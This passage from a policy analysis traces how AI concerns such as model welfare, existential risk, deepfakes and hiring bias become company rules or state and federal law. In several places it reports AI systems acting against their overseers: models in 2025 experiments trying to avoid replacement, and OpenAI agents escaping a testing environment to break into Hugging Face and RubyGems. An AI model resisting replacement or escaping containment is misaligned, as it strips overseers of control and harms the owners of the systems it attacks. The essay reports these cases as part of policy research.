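On the six-stage scale, opponents of AI personhood have therefore reached binding law, while advocates of model welfare have only a company rule. The two positions are compatible. In Utah, animals are not legal persons, but torturing a dog is a crime. A state could likewise forbid cruelty to AI systems without making them persons. Ohio's bill would make such a law much harder to justify, because it would settle by statute whether AI systems are sentient.

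### Suleyman and the Pope

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division and co-founded DeepMind, is the most prominent opponent of model welfare within the industry. In August 2025, he said he worried that people would believe in the illusion of conscious AI strongly enough to campaign for its rights (quoted in Willison, 2025). He wanted companies to build systems that never claim to have feelings.

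Suleyman's later essay, *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026), is mostly about control. He states flatly that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer, then argues that Anthropic is training Claude to believe that it may be conscious and may deserve rights. He warns that a system trained this way could come to act as though it were entitled to certain freedoms. Controlling something more intelligent than people is already an immense challenge, he writes, and controlling such a system "may well be impossible" if it believes it has rights.

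The warning about control does not depend on his certainty about consciousness, since even someone who thinks Claude might suffer could worry about teaching it to expect better treatment. But the argument applies mainly to the constitution. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes that document as an attempt to teach Claude why to behave in certain ways instead of giving it a list of principles. The argument applies less to storing old weights or cutting off abusive users, which Anthropic could do without telling Claude anything about its moral status.

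Some evidence also suggests that welfare training is not the main source of the danger. In the 2025 experiments described earlier, models from several developers, including some with no welfare programme, tried to avoid replacement. Welfare training might still make this behaviour worse. Researchers could test that by training two otherwise identical models, one with the passages on moral status and one without.

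Long and colleagues take the opposite position from Suleyman and recommend that companies train models to treat their own welfare as a serious question. Either policy makes a model's statements about itself less informative, because a model trained to deny having feelings, or to express uncertainty about them, would do so whether or not it had any.

A few well-placed people inside a company can block a concern as well as advance it. Suleyman has strong views about model welfare and far more authority at Microsoft than a researcher has. EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* reported in December 2026 that Microsoft would not adopt comparable measures and that he would oppose them for as long as he held his post.

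Pope Leo XIV objects on different grounds. On the day Anthropic announced its ban, he said in a sermon that the mind must not merely compile data, as algorithms do, but recall experiences whose meaning only the human soul can recognise. On 30 October he told a group of AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risked obscuring human responsibility, Catholic World News reported. If a machine could be legally at fault, the people who built or used it might escape blame. Ohio's bill rests on similar reasoning. This is a good argument against personhood, but it barely applies to Anthropic's ban, which gives Claude no legal rights and doesn't change the company's liability.

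Both men are closer to prevailing opinion than Anthropic is. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and security, the dominant view outside a small group of researchers and enthusiasts is that AI systems clearly have no welfare. Lawfare compares Anthropic's reasoning to that of people who decline to harm fish because they are unsure whether fish can suffer. Anthropic could act without persuading or overruling the sceptical majority, which a legislature would have had to do.

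### Insiders who failed

Having staff who hold a concern is not enough to make it policy. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Google had already suspended him for breaching confidentiality, and it dismissed him the following month, calling his claims "wholly unfounded". Fish had the same concern, but Anthropic hired him to investigate it, and he spoke in probabilities. Lemoine was certain, had no mandate to study the question and took his case to the press.

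Timnit Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades*, co-led Google's AI ethics team, so studying the harms of AI was part of her job. In late 2020, she and several colleagues wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, including their energy use, the prejudices in their training text, and fluent output that readers might mistake for understanding. Google was already using such models in its search engine. A manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees from it.

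Gebru asked who had reviewed the paper and why they objected, and said that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would discuss a date for leaving. She also sent colleagues an email criticising the company's record on diversity. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said the paper was submitted for review only a day before its deadline and ignored recent work on reducing energy use and bias. Her colleagues answered that Google often approved papers at equally short notice.

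Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a protest letter. The chief executive apologised for the distress the episode had caused, but Gebru did not return. Two months later Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company.

OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in 2026 is harder to interpret, because the company had publicly accepted their concern. In July it had disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It brought in METR to investigate. METR, the non-profit whose earlier proposal had led to companies' safety frameworks, published its report in late August. News of the dismissals came out on 1 October, and a week later the three researchers published a letter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI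 Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that the letter was addressed to three of OpenAI's oversight and advisory groups.

Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to preserve the ability to monitor AI models, and according to the letter he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

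OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders cannot judge who is right. If its account is accurate, the case is about confidentiality and reveals little about how insiders advance a concern. If the researchers are right, a company can endorse a concern, set up committees for it and still punish staff who act on it. The researchers also said the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. If so, the firings could weaken the influence of insiders who kept their jobs.

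Two differences between these cases and Anthropic's seem important. Fish had the support of the people above him, while Gebru's managers opposed her paper, and the support of thousands of colleagues did not change that. The burden on the company also differed. Gebru questioned a technology on which Google's main product increasingly relied, and the OpenAI researchers dealt with outsiders who were examining one of the company's most embarrassing failures. Fish and Bowman asked for measures that most customers would never notice. With so few cases, it is impossible to say which difference mattered more, especially since executives are more likely to support requests that place little burden on the company. The sample is also skewed because dismissals make the news, while managers' quiet decisions to accept or reject proposals usually do not.

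Failure inside a company did not end either concern. New York passed its law on biased hiring software a year after Gebru left Google, and California's law on frontier developers was in force before OpenAI dismissed its researchers. Employees who lose an argument inside a company can also make it publicly, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Both concerns had organised supporters and interested legislators outside the companies. Model welfare has few of either, so a change of mind at Anthropic would damage it far more.

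### Whether one company's rule is enough

Anthropic's measures put model welfare at the fourth stage of adoption, in which a concern becomes a company rule. The ban on cruelty would remain in the policy if Fish left, so model welfare counts as institutionalized within Anthropic.

Model welfare is not very secure as company policy. Anthropic revises its usage policy every year and could delete the model welfare clause without anyone's permission. Its promise to preserve retired models' weights is firmer, because Anthropic made it for the company's lifetime and would have to break it openly. Still, no court is likely to enforce that promise on a model's behalf.

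A company could also keep the ban after deciding that its models feel nothing. It might want to protect its image, or it might share the view of Jackson Stakeman, a manager at an AI services firm whom Goa quotes. Stakeman calls consciousness "a trap" and says AI systems reflect what people put into them, which he thinks is reason enough for the ban. The ban's survival would then be poor evidence that anyone at the company still took model welfare seriously.

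The AI industry as a whole has not institutionalized concern for model welfare. Safety frameworks also began at one company, Anthropic, but its main rivals adopted their own within months, and California later made them compulsory. More than a year after Anthropic first let its models end conversations, no large rival appears to have followed. Long and colleagues warned in 2024 against leaving AI welfare solely to private companies, but so far it has been left mostly to Anthropic.

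## Media attention, and the alarms of 2023 and 2026

Staff can change a company's policy without publicity if they persuade its executives. Anthropic, for example, began protecting its models before most people had heard of model welfare. Elected officials depend much more on the news to learn what voters, rivals and colleagues are likely to raise. A senator whom reporters keep asking about AI needs an answer, and announcing a bill is a good one. Heavy coverage can also take a subject away from the specialists who usually handle it, as Baumgartner and Jones described.

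The best evidence that news coverage has an effect of its own is an experiment that Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White published in *Science* in 2017. Editors tend to cover what people already care about, so a simple comparison cannot separate the effect of news from the effect of events. The researchers persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to take part. Small groups of these outlets published articles on a policy area, such as immigration or jobs, in a week the researchers chose at random. The articles led to about 13,000 extra Twitter posts on the policy area over the week, equal to about 63% of a normal day's volume, so a few small outlets can evidently increase national discussion of a subject. The experiment did not cover AI or measure what officials did afterwards.

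### Downs's attention cycle

Public attention also fades. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs argued that many domestic problems go through five stages:

1. Experts and interest groups are alarmed, but the public is not.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, which is confident that government can solve the problem quickly.
3. People learn what a solution would cost, including benefits that many of them would have to give up.
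4. They become discouraged or bored, and a newer problem attracts their attention.
5. The problem gets occasional bursts of interest, while the offices and programmes that officials created during the second stage carry on working.

Downs thought this cycle was most likely when most people did not suffer from the problem themselves and its causes benefited many people or a powerful minority. Both conditions hold for existential risk from AI. His third condition, that the problem is not exciting enough to hold attention for long, fits AI less well because the subject keeps returning to the news as new models are released.

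If Downs is right, advocates have to get a law passed, or at least an office set up, before the public realizes what solving the problem would require. The alarms of 2023 and 2026 are two cases where we can check whether they did.

### The letters of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio were among the signatories. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton. The statement contained no specific proposal, so people who opposed a pause could sign it too.

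Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a survey in which 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. No leading developer paused. Senator Chuck Schumer held nine private forums with executives, researchers and campaigners, which led to a policy outline in May 2024 but no binding law on frontier models.

The British government changed course more sharply. A week after the pause letter, it published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new legislation. In April it announced the Foundation Model Taskforce, partly to build Britain's own capability in large models. In May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of the three leading developers, and the official account of the meeting mentioned existential threats. He announced an international summit on AI safety in June, and by November the taskforce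 had become an institute for testing models.

In *Generative AI, generating crisis*, Cheung (2025) attributes the change to a sense of crisis and to the framing of AI as a threat to humanity. The taskforce's history supports this explanation, since the government repurposed it only weeks after setting it up. Sunak had other motives too, including giving Britain a leading international role. An analysis of ideas and framing can show that ministers adopted the language of crisis, but not what they would have done without it.

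The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but had not passed them by mid-2026.

The timing of binding laws suggests that media coverage was not their main cause. Negotiators agreed on the European Union's duties for the largest models near a peak of attention, in December 2023, but they were adding to an AI Act that was already far advanced. California passed its law on frontier developers more than two years after the 2023 letters. New York and Illinois followed, and all three states acted before the alarm of September 2026. The letters may have drawn some of the sponsors to the subject, but passing the laws still took years of ordinary legislative work.

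### Coxon's resignation and the reaction in Congress

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic after four months and given up his shares, wrote on X that people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that several current employees publicly agreed. One of them, Samuel Marks, wrote that human extinction could happen within a few years.

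Within three days dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. Their main proposals were:

| Proposal | Supporters | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Kill-switch bill | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Make developers build in an off switch that a person can operate |
| Select committee | Ruben Gallego (Democrat) | Create a bipartisan committee on AI |
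| Special session | Anna Paulina Luna (Republican) | Convene Congress specially to discuss AI |
| Ban on superintelligence | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Pause development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence |

Sanders and Casar presented their bill to ban artificial superintelligence on 23 September. It would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, which Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026) compares to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) notes that people in industry and government were themselves calling for a pause by then.

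Coxon did not inspire all of these ideas. Lieu and Moran had already written their bill, and by 3 September Sanders had announced his plan for a ban. Members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills by the middle of the month (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), and advocates had been lobbying for years. As Kingdon would have predicted, much of what members proposed in the first week had been prepared earlier.

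Congressional leaders reacted far less. The House was due to meet for only four more days before the November elections. Speaker Mike Johnson used some of that time for a narrow bill on data centres and gave no sign of planning anything broader. The Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had not decided whether to support a select committee. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their credibility. Many other Democrats described AI as a task for 2027, when they hoped to control Congress.

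On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the elections was essentially gone. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that a few senators still tried to fast-track two AI safety bills, but Republicans blocked the attempts.

People who agreed that AI was dangerous still disagreed about the remedy. On 15 September Sanders shared a stage in Washington with Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, at an event organised by the Future of Life Institute. Both demanded tougher rules and attacked the industry's power, but Sanders wanted a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*).

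The White House and the companies moved faster than Congress. Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to do so, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. No leading developer had done as much in 2023. Trump called AI safety warnings a "hoax" earlier in September, but on September 29 he signed a voluntary accord with AI executives. Florida also tried to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards, according to Lau and colleagues.

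Proposals in Congress became more detailed over the autumn. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a draft House bill that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers, and a plan from the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee to address catastrophic risks. By 4 December there were three serious bills on frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require official approval before any release of an advanced model.

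None of these proposals had become law. On 2 December, *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid* (Arnold and Amdur, 2026) still urged Congress to legislate and not leave the matter to the states. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) pointed out that the president, who preferred light regulation, might veto any bill. The firmest federal requirement came from the SI Force, a White House body that told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

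Three months after Coxon's post, attention had not faded the way Downs described, since the December bills were the strictest so far. But members had not yet voted on the costs, which is usually when enthusiasm weakens.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to media coverage. In 2023 a far more eminent group had given much the same warning as Coxon, but no comparable push for a ban followed. By September 2026 models were more capable, and AI agents had broken into real computer systems over the summer. More such news arrived in the same week. Wimbish and Dayen mention a report that OpenAI's agents had attacked the software service RubyGems two months before they attacked Hugging Face. Members of Congress were also two months from an election. Coxon's warning is probably why Congress reacted that week, and the incidents made the warning believable.

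Wimbish and Dayen mainly object that "mass panic" leads to bad policy, and that officials could use existing laws instead. The hurried proposals of September did not pass, so nobody can judge them by their effects. The delay that frustrated Coxon's supporters at least gave legislators time to write better bills.

### Testing whether legislators respond

An experiment with American state legislators avoids the problem of separating the effects of media coverage from those of the events covered. In late 2021 the political scientists Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislative offices. They randomly assigned each office one of six versions of the email. Some offices received a story, for example about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. Others received factual information from experts, and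 a control group received only basic information about the think tank. The emails also varied in whether they emphasised competition and the economy or ethics and social effects.

The researchers counted how many legislative offices clicked on links for more information, or registered for or attended a webinar on AI. Their journal article, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, reports that engagement was 34% higher among offices that received a story, and 28% higher among those that received expert information, than in the control group. The difference between the two was too small to matter. Emails about ethics did as well as emails about economics among legislators of both parties.

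Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions responded more, as did those that had not yet passed laws on AI. Legislators new to a subject may be easier to interest because they have not yet taken sides.

Random assignment makes this the strongest evidence in the section that a well-told story can attract officials' attention. But a click is a small commitment, and a staff member may have made it. The increases are relative to the control group, so a rise of a third could still mean that only a small share of offices took any interest. The emails also came from a think tank, so the result is little evidence of what a week of headlines would do.

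*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) examines whether public attention influenced Congress from 2017 to 2019. Schiff collected 4.9 million Twitter posts with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mentioned artificial intelligence. He then used time-series models to test whether a rise in one series accompanied or preceded a rise in another.

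In weeks when public posting was one standard deviation higher, members of Congress posted about 1.5 more messages on AI than their usual 6.7, a rise of 22%. A similar increase in *New York Times* coverage went with a 13% rise in congressional posts. Extra posts by Congress went with a rise of only about 2% in public posting. In a second model, which followed all three groups over later weeks, the public also led Congress.

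The pattern held when people discussed AI in general or its economic effects. For ethics, the estimated rise in congressional posts was 13%, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from chance. Schiff therefore found no special role for the public in drawing Congress's attention to ethics, though a small effect could have gone undetected.

Members of Congress became much more interested in ethics anyway. Almost none of their posts about AI discussed ethics at the start of 2017, but about half did by the end of 2019. Among the public, the share rose only from about 5 or 6% to 8%, so something other than public discussion must have caused most of the growth in Congress. Researchers and campaigners are more likely causes, since *Gender Shades* and the first bans on facial recognition appeared in those years.

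People who post with the hashtag #AI are not representative of the public, and many of them probably work in technology. An outside event, such as a new product or a scandal, could also have prompted the public and Congress to post in the same week. Schiff warns against reading the results as proof of cause and effect. Together with the email experiment, the results suggest that legislators will readily consider the ethics of AI when someone brings it to their attention, but that ordinary social media users were not doing so.

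### Was the public alarmed?

Media attention is a weaker explanation if years of warnings did not raise public concern. According to a widely repeated claim, concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. People who repeat it credit the Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI, and the likely source is the foundation's 2025 report. The report's press release, *On the Razor’s Edge*, describes a survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe, but it presents the public as on the verge of greater concern.

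That survey took place in June 2025 and cannot by itself measure a change over two years, so at least one of the two figures probably comes from another poll, perhaps with a different question. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), co-written by two of the foundation's own staff, contradicts the claim. It reported that November that concern about loss of control was holding steady, at around 60% in various polls. The reported fall is too poorly documented to count against the media explanation.

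Other polls suggest that worry about AI rose:

- Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found in a survey of about 5,600 American adults in early 2025 that worry about AI had increased since 2023, though most people still worried little.
- The Pew Research Center found that 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in 2026, up from 37% in 2021, as TechSpot reported.
- Gallup (2026) found growing concern about jobs, and a fall from 31% to 27% in the share of Americans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly.

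None of these questions was specifically about extinction, and answers depend heavily on wording. Many more people accept the danger of AI when a pollster describes it than think of it themselves. In Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI*, a 2025 poll of 1,509 American adults, 85% said they were concerned about losing human oversight, but only 58% were very or extremely concerned. The Existential Risk Observatory avoids suggesting an answer by asking people to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century. In its *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, about a quarter named AI or something similar.

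The idea of extinction also seems to do little to make people act. Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction came last. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and have nothing in their own lives to compare with an AI takeover. They also report that Americans rarely searched online for "AI regulation" until August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots.

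This test measured which messages people found compelling, not whether they would write to a legislator. It also took place almost a year before Coxon's post. Still, its results suggest that mass alarm about extinction is unlikely to have caused the laws that California and New York passed in 2025. Legislators may respond to experts and company insiders whose warnings they see in the news, without waiting for voters to share the worry. Someone who gives up valuable shares to speak is easier to take seriously than an anonymous petition.

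### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Critics of the 2023 pause letter also complained that existential risk distracts from present harms. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors responded to the letter by calling for attention to harms AI was already causing.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks this objection into parts. Critics say talk of extinction attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not exist yet. The paper finds little evidence that talk of extinction has any of these effects. ChatGPT, for example, is a simpler explanation for the surge in investment. Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what the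 critics would expect. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so it helps that others have tested the claim too.

In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks increased concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about immediate harms, which remained the greater worry.

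Newspaper debate in Sweden shows a similar pattern. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) analysed 74 opinion articles on AI published up to October 2023. Academics wrote 31 of them and politicians only 14. Short-term risks received more emphasis from 2022 onwards, the same period as the extinction warnings. The sample is small and comes from one country, but if the warnings had crowded out short-term risks, emphasis on those risks should have fallen.

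These studies measured what people believe and what newspapers print, but not how legislators spend their time, which is scarcer. The DEFIANCE Act, the best-documented case of a delayed law on present harms, does not fit the objection because it had already been stuck in the House for eight months when Coxon resigned. In September 2026 the House also spent time on data centres and none on superintelligence. A better test would compare committee hearings and staff time before and after that month. Issues clearly do compete for staff time to some extent. The senior Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong still supported a select committee on AI because it would spare the member's own staff from studying the subject.

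## Legal fit and weak opposition, and how AI bills pass

News coverage can make legislators want to do something about AI, but they still have to choose among hundreds of bills. They may pass the ones that they can attach to an existing law and that nobody powerful would lose from, with little regard for how serious the harm is or how well campaigners argue.

The uneven record of the four concerns gives this view some support. Human extinction would be far worse than a fake nude picture, yet nearly every state has a law on pornographic deepfakes and only a few have laws on frontier developers. The state laws against AI personhood are stronger evidence. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed them without a victim, an experiment, a wealthy donor or heavy press coverage. The laws cost companies nothing, and two of them just listed AI with other non-persons.

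### Who benefits and who pays

In the 1970s the political scientist James Q. Wilson began classifying policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or are spread thinly over many. People organise when they have a lot at stake. A company that expects to lose $10 million will hire a lobbyist, while a citizen who would gain two dollars won't even write a letter. Wilson distinguished four kinds of politics:

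| | Costs spread out | Costs concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits spread out** | Majoritarian | Entrepreneurial |
| **Benefits concentrated** | Client | Interest-group |

The politics of America's state pension is majoritarian, because nearly everyone pays for it and expects to receive it. A subsidy for one industry is client politics, and it often passes quietly because taxpayers barely notice the cost. Labour law sets employers against unions, and because both sides are organised, legislators look for a compromise. Entrepreneurial politics is the hardest for reformers, since a few companies have good reason to resist and most people who would benefit aren't following the issue. Someone has to rouse them, as Ralph Nader did when he campaigned for safer cars in the 1960s.

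Regulating existential risk is an example of entrepreneurial politics, because everyone would gain from avoiding a catastrophe but a handful of developers would pay for the precautions. Rules on algorithmic bias start out the same way, since they would benefit many job applicants and the costs would fall on relatively few software vendors. But civil rights groups already represent many of the people affected, so a bill on bias can easily turn into a contest between organised interests.

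Sexual deepfakes fit this pattern less neatly. A ban falls mainly on the people who make the images, and they can hardly lobby against it, because they would have to defend humiliating people. Concentrated costs seem to produce opposition only when the people who bear them can defend their position in public. Laws on election deepfakes are closer to client politics, though unusually the clients include the legislators who vote on them.

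Model welfare has the worst position of the four. Developers would pay, and the benefits would go to AI systems, which cannot vote, donate or organise. A campaigner like Nader, by contrast, could tell drivers that safety rules would protect them.

Wilson's categories apply to particular laws more than to whole subjects. A sponsor can therefore change a bill's prospects by changing who pays.

### What divides state legislators

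Political parties also affect a bill's chances, and Wilson's scheme leaves them out. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, investigated when AI bills split Republicans from Democrats. They surveyed state legislators and studied five laws from Idaho, Illinois and Colorado, treating two Illinois laws on hiring as a single case. They describe four possible triggers of a party fight:

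- Problem definition: a bill against secrecy in software attracts both parties, while one against racial bias revives an old quarrel.
- Policy tool: Republicans accept a duty to notify people more readily than a new regulator.
- Stakeholders: legislators take cues from the groups that support or oppose a bill.
- Policy subsystem: a bill that legislators treat as a policing matter inherits the existing divisions over policing.

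As a follow-up to the email experiment on stories and expert information, the researchers sent the survey to 7,355 legislators in December 2021, and 129 legislative offices in 44 states replied. Among respondents, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, and 65% of all respondents wanted to start regulating immediately. The parties disagreed about how to regulate, with 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans favoring formal regulation. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight.

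Opinions on particular uses of AI varied more. The table gives the share who thought the risks outweighed the benefits:

| Use of AI | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Police predictions of crime | 51% | 18% |
| Automation of work | 30% | 18% |
| Personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |

The parties differ most over the police and the armed forces, about which they already disagreed. Only about 2% of legislators responded, and roughly 43 of them were Democrats, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The gaps on policing and weapons are too large to attribute to chance, though legislators who answer a survey on AI may not think like their colleagues.

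Because AI can count as a matter of policing, insurance, education or technology in general, advocates have some choice about where to pursue a bill. Jacobson and her colleagues call this "subsystem shopping". Advocates look for the subsystem where their proposal has the fewest opponents, then adjust how they describe the problem, which remedy they propose and which witnesses they call to suit it.

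### Idaho's bail industry

In much of the United States, defendants must put up money to go home before trial, as a guarantee that they will return. Those who cannot afford it pay a fee to a bail company, which guarantees the full sum with an insurer's backing. Risk-assessment software threatens this business because judges can use its scores to release low-risk defendants without requiring money.

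The bail industry supported rules for such software when Idaho considered them in 2019. Jeff Clayton, who ran the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, was central to drafting and amending the bill and testified for it. The bill's sponsor, Representative Chaney, was a Republican in a Republican-dominated legislature.

Supporters first argued that the software could bring racial bias into decisions about release. One opponent replied that the tools did not consider race or nationality. Mark Manweiler, speaking for the state's criminal defence lawyers, said the existing bail system was the real injustice and called the bill a "solution in search of a problem".

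Chaney and Clayton then emphasised transparency, complaining that nobody could see how much weight the software gave to each factor. An ACLU representative also interested some of the bill's opponents by describing a lawsuit over algorithms that Idaho had used in Medicaid decisions. Legislators could now see the bill as a limit on the state's use of technology rather than a judgment on bail. The bill had only narrowly left committee, but it passed unanimously after Chaney removed the requirement that tools be free of bias.

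In Wilson's terms, this was client politics. Bail insurers stood to gain a great deal, while those who stood to lose included defendants who might have gone home sooner and who had little say. One of the first American laws on risk-assessment software therefore owed much to an industry that many campaigners against racial bias wanted to abolish.

### Hiring, insurance and facial recognition

In 2019, Illinois passed a law that required employers to tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews and to get their consent. Businesses hardly objected, and two of the three witnesses who registered support in one committee represented the Chamber of Commerce. Representative Flowers, a Democrat, worried that notification would do nothing about discrimination and might give employers cover for using the software.

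In 2021 the state amended the law to require employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity if they relied solely on AI to select people for in-person interviews. The amendment had no enforcement provisions, but a small group of Republicans voted against it. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that the earlier agreement was shallow. Democrats may have seen a weak rule as a first step, while Republicans may have seen it as a way to avoid stronger ones.

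Colorado's two laws contrast more sharply. A 2021 law required insurers to test their own systems for discrimination and report the results. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or sought major exemptions, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. It passed on a party-line vote.

A year later, the state restricted facial recognition in policing and public schools, and some Republicans who had fought the insurance law voted for the bill. All six academics who gave evidence supported it. Only two witnesses opposed it, one from a security trade association and one from Clearview AI, a facial recognition company founded in 2017. The police would use the software, but they did not all support its makers, and a representative of the state's police chiefs favoured a pause.

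The facial recognition law was stricter than the insurance law, so strictness alone cannot explain why the insurance law caused a partisan fight. Established insurers opposed regulation together, whereas Clearview was a newcomer whose customers did not defend it. But the bills also differed in how much they concerned race, whether they covered government or private business, and which experts testified. Two laws are too few to separate the effects of these differences.

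A bigger limitation is that the study covers only laws that passed. It can show how opponents weakened or divided support for a bill, but not how often they killed one, which is the evidence that matters most for this explanation. The cases also end in 2022, before AI developers had organised much lobbying in the states. Jacobson and colleagues expect cooperation between the parties to become harder as that lobbying improves.

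### Adding deepfakes to existing crimes

Legal fit is easiest to see in the laws on sexual deepfakes. By 2019 more than 40 states had banned sharing real intimate images without consent. Legislators could often cover fakes by widening the definition of an image. The offence, penalties and exceptions already existed, and prosecutors knew how to use them. By the end of 2020, the supreme courts of Vermont, Illinois and Minnesota had also rejected free-speech challenges to their states' bans.

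Other states followed Virginia's 2019 example, according to *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes*, a tracker from MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation. Illinois added "digitally altered" images to its existing civil remedies in 2023, and South Dakota added computer-generated material to its child pornography laws in 2024. That year, 22 states passed 29 laws on explicit deepfakes.

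Legislators had no equally convenient law to extend to election deepfakes. They had to write new rules about political speech, which American courts protect strongly. Fewer states have passed laws on election deepfakes than on sexual ones. Legal fit would explain this difference, but so would sympathy for the victims of sexual images.

Most states already had a suitable law in 2019 but waited about five years to amend it, so legal fit does not explain the timing. The existing law made the amendment easy once legislators wanted it.

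### California's two attempts

California offers an unusually close comparison of two bills on the same subject. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. The main differences were:

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
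| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down fully | No such duty |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Cloud companies | Must check customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model | No such duty |
| Highest fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training | $1 million |

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so a first fine could have exceeded $10 million. SB 53 mostly required safety plans like those the largest developers already had, and its lighter treatment of smaller companies weakened the argument that it would crush start-ups.

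SB 53 accordingly met weaker opposition than SB 1047. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz fought SB 1047, and several California Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto it. Anthropic judged that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but did not fully endorse it. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Trade groups still objected, but the other large developers campaigned against it much less.

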